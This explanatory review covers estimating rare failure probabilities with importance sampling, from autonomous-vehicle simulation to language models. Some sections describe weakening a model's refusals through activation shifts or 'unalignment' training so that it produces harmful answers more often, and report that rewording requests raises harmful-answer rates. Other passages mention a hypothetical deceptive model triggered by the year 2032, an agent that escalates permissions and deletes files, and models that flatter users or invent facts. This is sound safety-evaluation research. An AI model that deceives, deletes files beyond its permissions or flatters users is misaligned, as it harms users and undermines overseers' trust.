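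Training with the mask can also improve the forecast without straightening the tail, because the error shrinks when the high scores all fall and move closer together. To separate the two effects, Schwarzer and Niekum recalculated the improvement factor after restoring roughly the spread that the scores would have had on a straightened version of the original tail. A factor below 1 means the forecast is worse than before training. With this adjustment, the factor for training with the mask fell from 185 to 0.20 in a later version of the password game and from 6.4 to 0.18 on toxic prompts. Other ways of adjusting for the spread would give other values, so they treat the result as a diagnostic, but it suggests that the gain in these runs came from lower, more tightly grouped scores.

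The gentler version limits changes in the spread and lets a score that has fallen rise back towards its original value. After the same adjustment, it still improved the squared error by factors of 3.45 in the password game and 3.18 on toxic prompts, so most of its gain seems to come from a straighter tail. It reduced the highest risks much less, however, and each of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts included at least one prompt whose probability of an offensive answer rose, in the worst case about tenfold.

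Training against a score can also make the score less informative. A model might avoid starting its reply with the password but reveal it a few words later. A check for this used 8,064 longer replies sampled from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, in 170 of them only after the first token. Neither trained version revealed it.

Forecastability training needs scores from deployment-sized sets of queries, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later make many forecasts from small tests. In both experiments, the training sets contained the rare kinds of queries or layouts that the small evaluation sets usually missed, and the final tests used the same kinds. A developer who doesn't know that a failure mode exists may have no examples of it to train on.

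## How does importance sampling measure a very small probability?

Importance sampling draws samples from a proposal distribution and reweights the failures among them. This measures the failure probability directly, whereas a tail forecast extrapolates it, but it works only if the proposal distribution produces those failures.

Let p(x) be the probability of an outcome x under the target distribution, which describes the system in use, and let q(x) be its probability under the proposal. An outcome might be one answer from a language model or one simulated car journey. Let h(x) be 1 if the outcome is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability f is the average of h over draws from the target distribution, written E_p[h]. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

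f = E_p[h] = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] h(x) = E_q[(p/q) h].

The last expression is an average over draws from the proposal q, so the tester draws k outcomes from q, counts each failure as w = p/q instead of 1, and divides the total by k.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is f. The only requirement, called the support condition, is that q(x) is above zero for every failure the target distribution can produce (given in a general form in Owen and Zhou, 2020). The proposal can give safe outcomes zero probability, because they add nothing to the total.

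An unbiased estimate can still vary wildly from one repetition to the next. Let w̄ be the average weight of failures as they occur under the target distribution. The variance of the estimate is (f w̄ − f²)/k, so its typical relative error is

√[(w̄/f − 1)/k].

In plain Monte Carlo sampling every weight is 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(kf), as before, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100/f draws.

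The ideal proposal is the target distribution restricted to failures, q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/f. Every weight then equals f, so a single draw gives the exact answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains the unknown f. A usable proposal should approximate it by producing the various failures in roughly the same proportions as the target distribution does.

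### A normal-tail example

Suppose Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when Z exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and plain sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it to within 10%.

If the proposal is instead a normal distribution centred at 5, with the same standard deviation, about half the draws are failures, and a draw at x has weight e^(12.5 − 5x). A draw at 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and a draw at 6 as only 0.025 millionths. The ratio w̄/f is 6.7, so about 570 draws are enough for an error of 10%. Plain sampling needs roughly 600,000 times as many.

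Suppose next that the system also fails when Z is below −4.5. This adds 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability, for a total of 3.68 × 10⁻⁶, and 92% of failures now come from the lower region. The proposal still meets the support condition, since a normal density is positive everywhere, but it produces a value below −4.5 only about once in 10²¹ draws. A tester who makes 570 draws will get the same results as before, with an estimate near 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is now about 13 times too low, and a calculated error of about 10%.

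The estimator is still unbiased in the technical sense. A draw from the lower region would have a weight of at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵, which would push the estimated probability into the trillions. Estimates this large are so rare that no tester will ever get one, but they are large enough to offset all the underestimates in the expected value.

### Why a small reported error proves little

The tester calculates the reported error from the same draws as the estimate. If the proposal misses a region, neither the estimate nor the reported error includes that region's large weights. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but warns that it can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

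Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the usual check, stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance, is unsound. A tester who uses it will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, but the number of draws needed depends on the target and the proposal and can be arbitrarily large. The stopping point in their proof is astronomically large, so they also gave a small example. They used counts of heads from 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true answer was 1. In a run of up to a million draws, the estimated error stayed fairly small and was misleading about the actual error.

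A better criterion is based on the failures that occur in reality. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a failure drawn at random from the target distribution and divide its weight by f. They prove that, for a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges to the right answer exactly when this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. In the two-sided example, the ratio is above 4 × 10²⁰ for 92% of failures, so 570 draws are far too few. A tester can check this condition only by knowing what the real failures are. Seeing many failures in the sample doesn't guarantee convergence, because Beh and colleagues describe cases in which the expected number of sampled failures grows without limit and the estimate still doesn't converge.

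### Mixtures

A common remedy is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share of the draws comes from the target distribution. If that share is 10%, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. The table gives the approximate number of draws needed for a 10% error in the example.

| Proposal | Failure above 5 only | Failure above 5 or below −4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution (plain sampling) | 350 million | 27 million |
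| Normal centred at 5 | 570 | 4 × 10²³ |
| 90% normal centred at 5, 10% target | 640 | 250 million |
| Half normal centred at 5, half at −4.5 | 1,200 | 940 |

The defensive mixture needs only slightly more samples when the original proposal is good, and at most about ten times as many as plain sampling when it is bad. But it samples the lower region only through its plain draws. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including a failure from there, so the tester would usually still report a confident underestimate. The mixture in the last row works well because its designer already knew about both regions.

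*Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* argues that a proposal can miss the less significant failure regions and still be efficient. In the example, a proposal centred at −4.5 would miss the failures above 5, but the estimate would be only about 8% too low. However, a tester can't tell whether an undiscovered region is minor.

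### Tuning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

When the tester doesn't know where to centre the proposal, the cross-entropy method can find a suitable place in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each outcome is to failure. The tester draws a sample, keeps the most dangerous outcomes (say, the top 10%), and reweights them to match the target distribution. The tester then picks the next proposal from a chosen family of distributions, taking the one that best fits the reweighted outcomes. These steps repeat until the cut-off score for keeping an outcome reaches the failure threshold. The tester then makes the final estimate from fresh draws.

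In the normal example, with Z as the score and a fixed standard deviation of 1, the first sample comes from the target distribution. The top 10% of its values lie above 1.28 and have a mean of about 1.75, so the next proposal is centred on that mean. With large samples, the centre then moves to about 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.19, which is the mean of all values above 5.

The best-fitting proposal q minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal q* to q, which is the average of ln[q*(x)/q(x)] over real failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that, if this logarithm doesn't vary too much, the number of draws needed is roughly e raised to the power of the divergence. That is 1/f draws for plain sampling and about 5 for the proposal centred at 5 in the one-sided example. Five draws are enough to get the order of magnitude right, but not to get the error down to 10%.

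A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the weights have finite variance. If the tester also tunes the standard deviation, the best normal proposal for values above 5 has a standard deviation of only 0.18. Its upper tail falls much faster than the target's, so the weights grow without limit and their variance is infinite. Beh and colleagues proved that, for a normal target with a flat failure boundary, the optimally tuned proposal needs far fewer draws than plain sampling to start giving good estimates. They conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once the sample is large enough for both methods. Whether tuning helps as much with failure regions of other shapes is an open question.

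The method also depends on the score and the family of proposals. With Z as the score, it would move the proposal towards 5 and never search the region below −4.5. Even with a score that detected both regions, a single normal distribution couldn't cover them efficiently. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimation often requires a proposal with several peaks.

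### Checking the weights

Testers often report an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. This measure has known limitations, and Elvira (2018) reviews the assumptions and approximations behind it and suggests alternatives.

For 570 draws from the normal centred at 5, the effective sample size among the failures is about 85, whether or not the system also fails below −4.5. A low value means that a few draws dominate the estimate, but the value can be high even when the draws miss a failure region. Including the safe draws doesn't help, because the effective sample size then falls to a handful in both cases, even though the estimate is sound when the system doesn't fail below −4.5.

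Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed accepting the estimate if the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 0.01. They also gave a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of a million points at random, while the target distribution puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the heavy point. All its weights will then be equal, so the check will pass even though the sample misses half of the target distribution.

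### Why long sequences are harder

The weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios p/q at each step, so small differences compound. Suppose each step has two options, with probabilities of 50% and 50% under the target distribution and 60% and 40% under the proposal. The table shows how unequal the weights of whole sequences become.

| Steps | Average squared weight | Draws needed by the divergence rule |
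|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | about 1 |
| 100 | 59 | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 700 million |

The average weight is 1 in every row, but with 1,000 steps nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few very large ones make up the total. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. The two columns also differ greatly, which is why Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor guide to the number of draws needed.

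The calculation assumes that the changes at each step don't make failure more likely. A good proposal changes the probabilities mainly at steps that affect whether a failure occurs and leaves the other steps unchanged, so their ratios stay at 1. The same problem arises with a proposal for a language model, because an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

### Early tests on automated vehicles

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often an automated car would come dangerously close to a collision. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California, with the automated car and five other vehicles. The target distribution came partly from recorded highway traffic. About 500 numbers described each run, including starting positions, speeds and the parameters of a neural network that drove the other vehicles.

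A run counted as dangerous if the shortest time to collision fell below a threshold. For one driving system, the researchers also ran 1.3 million plain simulations as ground truth. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
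| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Importance sampling helped with the rarer events but did not improve precision at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was 19% below the ground truth, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 simulations the researchers used to tune the proposal distribution.

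Across their experiments, the tuned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For a second driving system, which used camera images, the importance sampling estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds, and less than half as high at one of them. The researchers had no larger set of plain samples for this system, so they couldn't tell whether importance sampling had missed some failures. Two years later, *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that searches for failure modes while estimating their frequency.

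### Larger speed-ups

Feng, Sun and colleagues obtained much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles normally drive as people do, but at selected moments the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. To weight a journey, they divided the natural probability of the manoeuvre at each time step by its probability in the test, then multiplied these ratios together. Because most of the driving stays natural, most of the ratios are 1, which limits weight degeneracy.

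In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, crashes occurred in about one in 310 tests under importance sampling, compared with one in 6.3 million under natural traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, importance sampling needed an average of 91,000 tests and plain sampling needed 190 million. Crashes were 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights, which made each one less informative.

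The estimates agreed with the ground truth, which came from 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic. But at the measured crash rate, those drives would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the ground truth was uncertain by more than a quarter. The comparison could detect an error as large as the one in the normal example, but not whether the estimates had missed a type of crash that makes up a few per cent of the total.

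In another version of the training method, the proposal being trained also generated its own training data. It produced more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues explain that the best data for improving a proposal come largely from situations that the proposal itself rarely produces. They avoided the problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

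They also tested a real car on two tracks, with virtual vehicles added to its view of the road. The estimates reached the chosen precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million on each. These speed-ups of about 100,000-fold are the largest they report, but it was not feasible to check the estimates by running 20 million tests with plain sampling.

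Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulated traffic. The study modelled roads and other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather. In the traffic study from Leeds, a learned simulation produced thousands of times too many crashes, and importance sampling would have reproduced that error precisely. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list how simulation fidelity affects safety claims as one of the basic unanswered questions in scenario-based vehicle testing.

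### Certificates against underestimation

*Black-Box Rare-Event Simulation for Safety Testing of AI Agents* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an overview that emphasizes the problem of underestimation. It reports that adaptive methods such as cross-entropy work well in practice but have theoretical limitations, and it ends with a method designed to overestimate the probability rather than underestimate it.

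*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) introduced this method. The tester first runs simulations and trains a neural network to separate failures from safe outcomes. The tester then draws the boundary cautiously, so that the region marked as failing should contain the entire true failure region and some safe outcomes. Importance sampling estimates the probability of this larger region, using proposals centred on its most likely points. If the larger region contains every failure, its probability is an upper bound on f. The certificate therefore limits the risk of underestimating f but does not guarantee an accurate estimate of it.

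Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that an upper bound can be too conservative, and propose a version that gives tighter estimates. They needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, and reported a more than 600-fold gain when estimating how often a classifier mislabels traffic signs.

The certificate still depends on an assumption about the shape of the failure region. For example, the tester might assume that if a car crashes when another vehicle cuts in at a certain distance, it will also crash at any shorter distance. A few simulations can then establish the outcome for a whole range of cases. Without an assumption like this, no finite number of simulations can rule out a separate failure region that none of them reached.

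## How well has importance sampling worked on language models?

GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. A rare failure may correspond to too many of these for a tester to design a proposal by listing them. Researchers have instead searched for inputs that cause the failure, altered the target model so that it fails more often, or trained a new model to serve as the proposal.

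### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) set the first benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the model's most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. They defined eight input distributions, with inputs 21 to 34 tokens long. One consists of English words drawn according to their frequency, and another of random hexadecimal characters. The task was to estimate the probability that a given target token would be the model's top choice.

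The researchers estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would have less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is 10⁻⁷. The "true" values are rough at the bottom of the range, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

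Two of their methods use importance sampling. Both rely on the target token's logit, the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's logit. The tester draws 256 inputs and calculates the logit's gradient for each, which gives a linear estimate of how much every possible token at every position would raise the logit. Averaging these gradients gives each token a score s at each position. The tester multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), where T controls the strength of the change, and rescales the results to add up to one. The next 256 inputs come from this new distribution, and the process repeats for 256 rounds. Each round yields a weighted estimate of the target's probability, and the tester averages these estimates.

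ITGIS scores each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two input tokens are identical, no single token looks useful.

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal multiplies each input's original probability by e^(M/T), where M is the target's logit for that input, and again rescales the results. The tester can't draw from this distribution directly, so they take a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step, the tester picks a position at random and uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token. A fixed rule then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under the proposal. The tester discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and weights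 the remaining inputs.

MHIS used 50% more model calls than its nominal budget, because the discarded steps didn't count towards the budget. Its weights depend on a rescaling constant that the tester estimates from the same walk, so the method's final estimate isn't exactly unbiased.

### Estimating without a failing example

Both search methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such an input, which they call activation extrapolation. Just before choosing a token, each of their models represents the input as a list of 512 numbers, its activations, and a fixed linear calculation turns these into logits. A tester can record the activations for ordinary inputs and extrapolate from their distribution to estimate how often the target token would have the highest logit.

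The better of the two extrapolation methods is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). The tester records activations for 65,536 random inputs and finds the smallest shift from the average, relative to how much the activations normally vary, that would give the target token the highest score. The tester then splits each recorded list of activations into a part along the direction of that shift and a remainder, scaled so that the two are uncorrelated. QLD assumes that the two parts are fully independent, so the tester pairs every first part with every remainder to produce about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these in which the target token scores highest, which the tester can compute by sorting instead of checking every pair.

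If the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually high, and both contribute equally, QLD can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸ with about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If one part alone decides the outcome, QLD is no better than plain sampling.

The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates are typically off, converted from the mean squared error of the logarithms that Wu and Hilton report. The last row shows the error from guessing the same well-chosen probability for every token, which is about the best a tester could do after plain sampling found nothing.

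| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method at every model size, but it was only modestly better than a constant guess. ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, but MHIS did not, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. Accuracy also varied with the type of input. On the four-layer model, the typical error of MHIS ranged from a factor of 2.7 for prompts that match letters with words to a factor of 10.5 for strings of capitalised programming terms.

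These errors would probably be larger in practice. Before scoring a method, the researchers used the true probabilities of other tokens from the same distribution to fit a correction to its estimates. The correction removes consistent bias and replaces estimates of zero with more sensible values. A developer worried about a real failure would rarely have dozens of equally rare events with known probabilities from which to fit such a correction.

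With many more samples, QLD's accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the search methods. More data can't remove the remaining error, which comes from treating the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also uses the activations, but applies a form of splitting to the same kind of problem.

### The case for looking inside the model

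Wu and Hilton still favour methods that need no failing example. Their example is a model that applies SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives one particular code is computationally infeasible, so a method that relies on search would estimate that code's probability as zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

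*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave an example closer to the worry behind the research, a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never produce an input with the right clues. Another motive is practical, since a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to training the model on failures that the search has found, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Training against an estimate calculated from activations could reduce failures that no search has found.

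The SHA-256 argument shows that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example, but it depends on knowing that the output is effectively random. If someone had programmed an exception for a single input, the same reasoning would not reveal it. An estimator for the 2032 case would have to detect the exception in the model's internal structure, which is much harder than assuming that two sets of numbers are independent.

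Both authors worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since turned to a more basic goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, for any neural network, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. When the structure is simple, using it can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, a tester can estimate the three probabilities separately with a few million samples and multiply them. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

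So far ARC has pursued this goal on problems much simpler than language models, including networks with random weights and two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method without sampling substantially beat Monte Carlo on wide, untrained networks, both in theory and in experiments. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a contributor to ARC's agenda called the 2024 benchmark a negative result for the agenda, though not a conclusive one, because the method the agenda had inspired did worse than the baseline.

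### Rare answers from an altered model

A user's query is usually fixed, but the model's answer to it varies by chance. Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single query in this setting. One answer per query is not enough for this estimate. When they sampled Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use a proposal that fails more often. They create it by shifting the target model's internal activations during generation, which weakens its tendency to refuse. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often, but those answers resemble the target model's own failures less closely, and the importance weights become more unequal.

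Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target. The first is mixing, which draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. If both models count equally in the average, no token can be more than twice as likely under the target as under the proposal. This per-token limit is weaker than the defensive mixture of the previous section, which limits the weight of the whole answer. The weight of a 100-token answer could in principle still reach 2¹⁰⁰.

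The second adjustment is switching, in which the altered model writes the first part of the answer and the target model writes the rest. The ratios after the switch are all exactly 1, so if the switch comes after 20 tokens, the weight depends on only those 20. Combined with equal mixing, this limits the weight to 2²⁰, or about a million. Switching works best for failures that are largely decided by the opening of an answer, and would help less with an answer that begins safely and goes wrong near the end.

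Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point together. They generate answers with many random settings, keep those the judge marks as harmful, and weight them to match the target model. They then choose the setting that makes these weighted failures most probable. They tune it on 10% of the queries and use the same setting for all of them. The tuned proposal had a lower error than proposals with other strengths for every target model.

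The researchers tested the estimates by comparing 1,000 answers per query from the proposal with 10,000 from the target model. The two generally agreed. Across the researchers' experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

The comparison leaves out every query for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, which is 82% of queries for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. A better method is most needed for these queries, but the experiment has nothing to check its estimates against. The exclusion also means that the plain estimates for some of the remaining queries are too high. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the plain estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, or at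 least ten times the true value.

The method also worked on queries that don't ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models would flatter the user or invent facts in reply to 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

### What rewording does to the estimates

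Angell and colleagues collected 25 paraphrases of each request and found that rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest paraphrase.

A direct check supported the high estimates. For each request in a subset of 100, the researchers drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

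| Target model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The table compares the original wording with the riskiest of 25 rewordings, so it shows how widely the probability varies between wordings, not that rewording usually raises it. If the original were a random pick from all 26 wordings, it would be the riskiest only about 4% of the time.

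No comparable check exists for the low estimates. The smallest non-zero estimate in the paper is 5 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4, and confirming it to within 10% would take about 20 trillion ordinary answers. A very low estimate might mean that the query is nearly safe, or that the altered model fails in different ways from the target and its samples missed the target's most likely failures. Plain sampling can expose an estimate that is far too high, but it can expose one that is far too low only if the true probability is large enough to observe.

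The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only through a company's servers. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend the method to reasoning models and to conversations, where the importance weight becomes a product over every token of the reasoning or every turn. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so unequal importance weights would be a greater problem there than in a short answer.

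### Training a proposal from scratch

Testers need examples of the failure to build and tune Angell and colleagues' altered model, and they may not have any if the failure is rare enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for examples by training the proposal with a surrogate signal. The surrogate has to rise as the failure becomes more likely, even in answers where the failure doesn't occur. It needn't define the failure, because the tester uses an exact yes-or-no test to calculate the final estimate.

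The proposal starts as a copy of the target model. In each round of training, the copy generates a batch of answers, and the researchers update its parameters to raise the surrogate. A penalty limits how far the copy's token probabilities move from the original's. If the penalty is too small, training concentrates on a few easy routes to the failure and the estimates come out far too low, but failures stay rare if it is too large. The researchers adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the effective sample size shows that the importance weights have become too unequal. After 300 rounds, they freeze the proposal, draw fresh answers and weight them as usual.

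Researchers tested iterative unalignment on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. The tokens were ordinary and mostly harmless, and the researchers chose them because their probabilities can be checked.

The check works even if the event never occurs in the sample. At each step of an ordinary continuation, the model assigns a probability to the target token, whether or not it draws that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many continuations, gives the true probability of the event. For example, if the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, a single continuation gives 10⁻⁹. For the rarest events, this method produced reference values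 with a standard error of about 1%, whereas counting occurrences would have taken around 10¹¹ continuations to reach 10%.

The researchers compared how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 answers after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training takes a lot of computation, but iterative unalignment still used about 950 times less in total. Across all 80 single-token tests with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the median reduction in computation was 5,670-fold, including training.

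For more common events, the training takes more compute than it saves. The table covers events in which three particular words appear in order within ten tokens.

| Probability of the event | Answers needed, plain sampling | Answers needed after training | Total cost compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times higher |
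| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times lower |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times lower |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times lower |

When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover six orderings, and the largest saving fell to a factor of 11. For single tokens within ten steps, at probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 350 sampled answers on GPT-2 Small and 1,450 on the larger Gemma-2.

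Yang and colleagues didn't run Angell and colleagues' method because it needs examples of the event. They trained proposals that only shifted the model's activations, using the same surrogate and penalty, and these saved less than proposals that changed the weights. When they tuned activation shifts with a version of the cross-entropy method, they found no measurable gain over plain sampling on the 50-token events.

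### Whether the surrogate covers the failure

For a single token, the surrogate is the logarithm of the token's probability, averaged over the continuation. It is hard to imagine a more informative signal, and no equivalent is available for an event such as "the answer would help someone commit fraud". A tester wouldn't need iterative unalignment for single-token events, since the calculation that supplies the reference values is more accurate. The experiments show that training can find a good proposal when the surrogate is good, but not how often a good surrogate exists.

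Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important files. A surrogate could reward the delete command alone. Some samples would be wasted on attempts without the necessary permissions, but the final test would give them a weight of zero, so the estimate would stay correct. It is worse for a surrogate to miss some of the failures. If the agent could also destroy the files by overwriting them, a surrogate for the delete command would leave overwriting rare in the proposal, perhaps rarer than in the original model. The penalty can't correct this omission, and the effective sample size wouldn't reveal it, because that measure reflects only the failures that the proposal has produced.

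The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they tested far simpler events than an agent deleting files. Their longest continuations had 50 tokens. Each proposal also applies to one event and one prompt, so estimating the risk of 300 queries would mean training 300 proposals, unless one proposal could serve several queries.

### Following a path back to the safe model

Logit path extrapolation also starts from an altered model but doesn't use importance weights. At every token, the tester blends the logits of the target model and the altered model, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the altered model. Harmful answers become steadily rarer as α rises from 0 to 1, and the method assumes that the logarithm of their rate falls linearly with α, at least once the rate is below 50%.

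The tester first draws ten answers from each of a series of blends, starting near the target model and moving away until at least half of a blend's answers are harmful. The tester then moves back towards the target, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, and stops when a step yields no harmful answers. To get the estimate, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 1.

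Suppose the harmful rate is 32% at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 3% at 0.7. The fitted line then gives a rate of about 0.09% at α = 1. But the 3% comes from only three harmful answers out of 100. If there had been two by chance, the estimate would be 0.03%, and with five it would be 0.29%. The stopping rule also adds bias. A blend with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 100, and when it does, the tester records a rate of at least 1%.

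The developers of logit path extrapolation compared it with importance sampling and plain sampling on Qwen 3 4B, using 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They took the prompts that drew no harmful answer in 100 attempts and divided them by whether 100,000 attempts produced at least one. They measured how reliably each method gave higher estimates to the prompts that could fail. Logit path extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling.

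The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts. It doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, since a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would rank the prompts equally well. The ranking is enough for a developer deciding which prompts to investigate, but forecasting failures in deployment requires accurate probabilities.

The comparison with importance sampling is also limited, because the baseline drew its samples directly from the altered model, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable. It shows only that extrapolation beat a basic form of importance sampling on one model.

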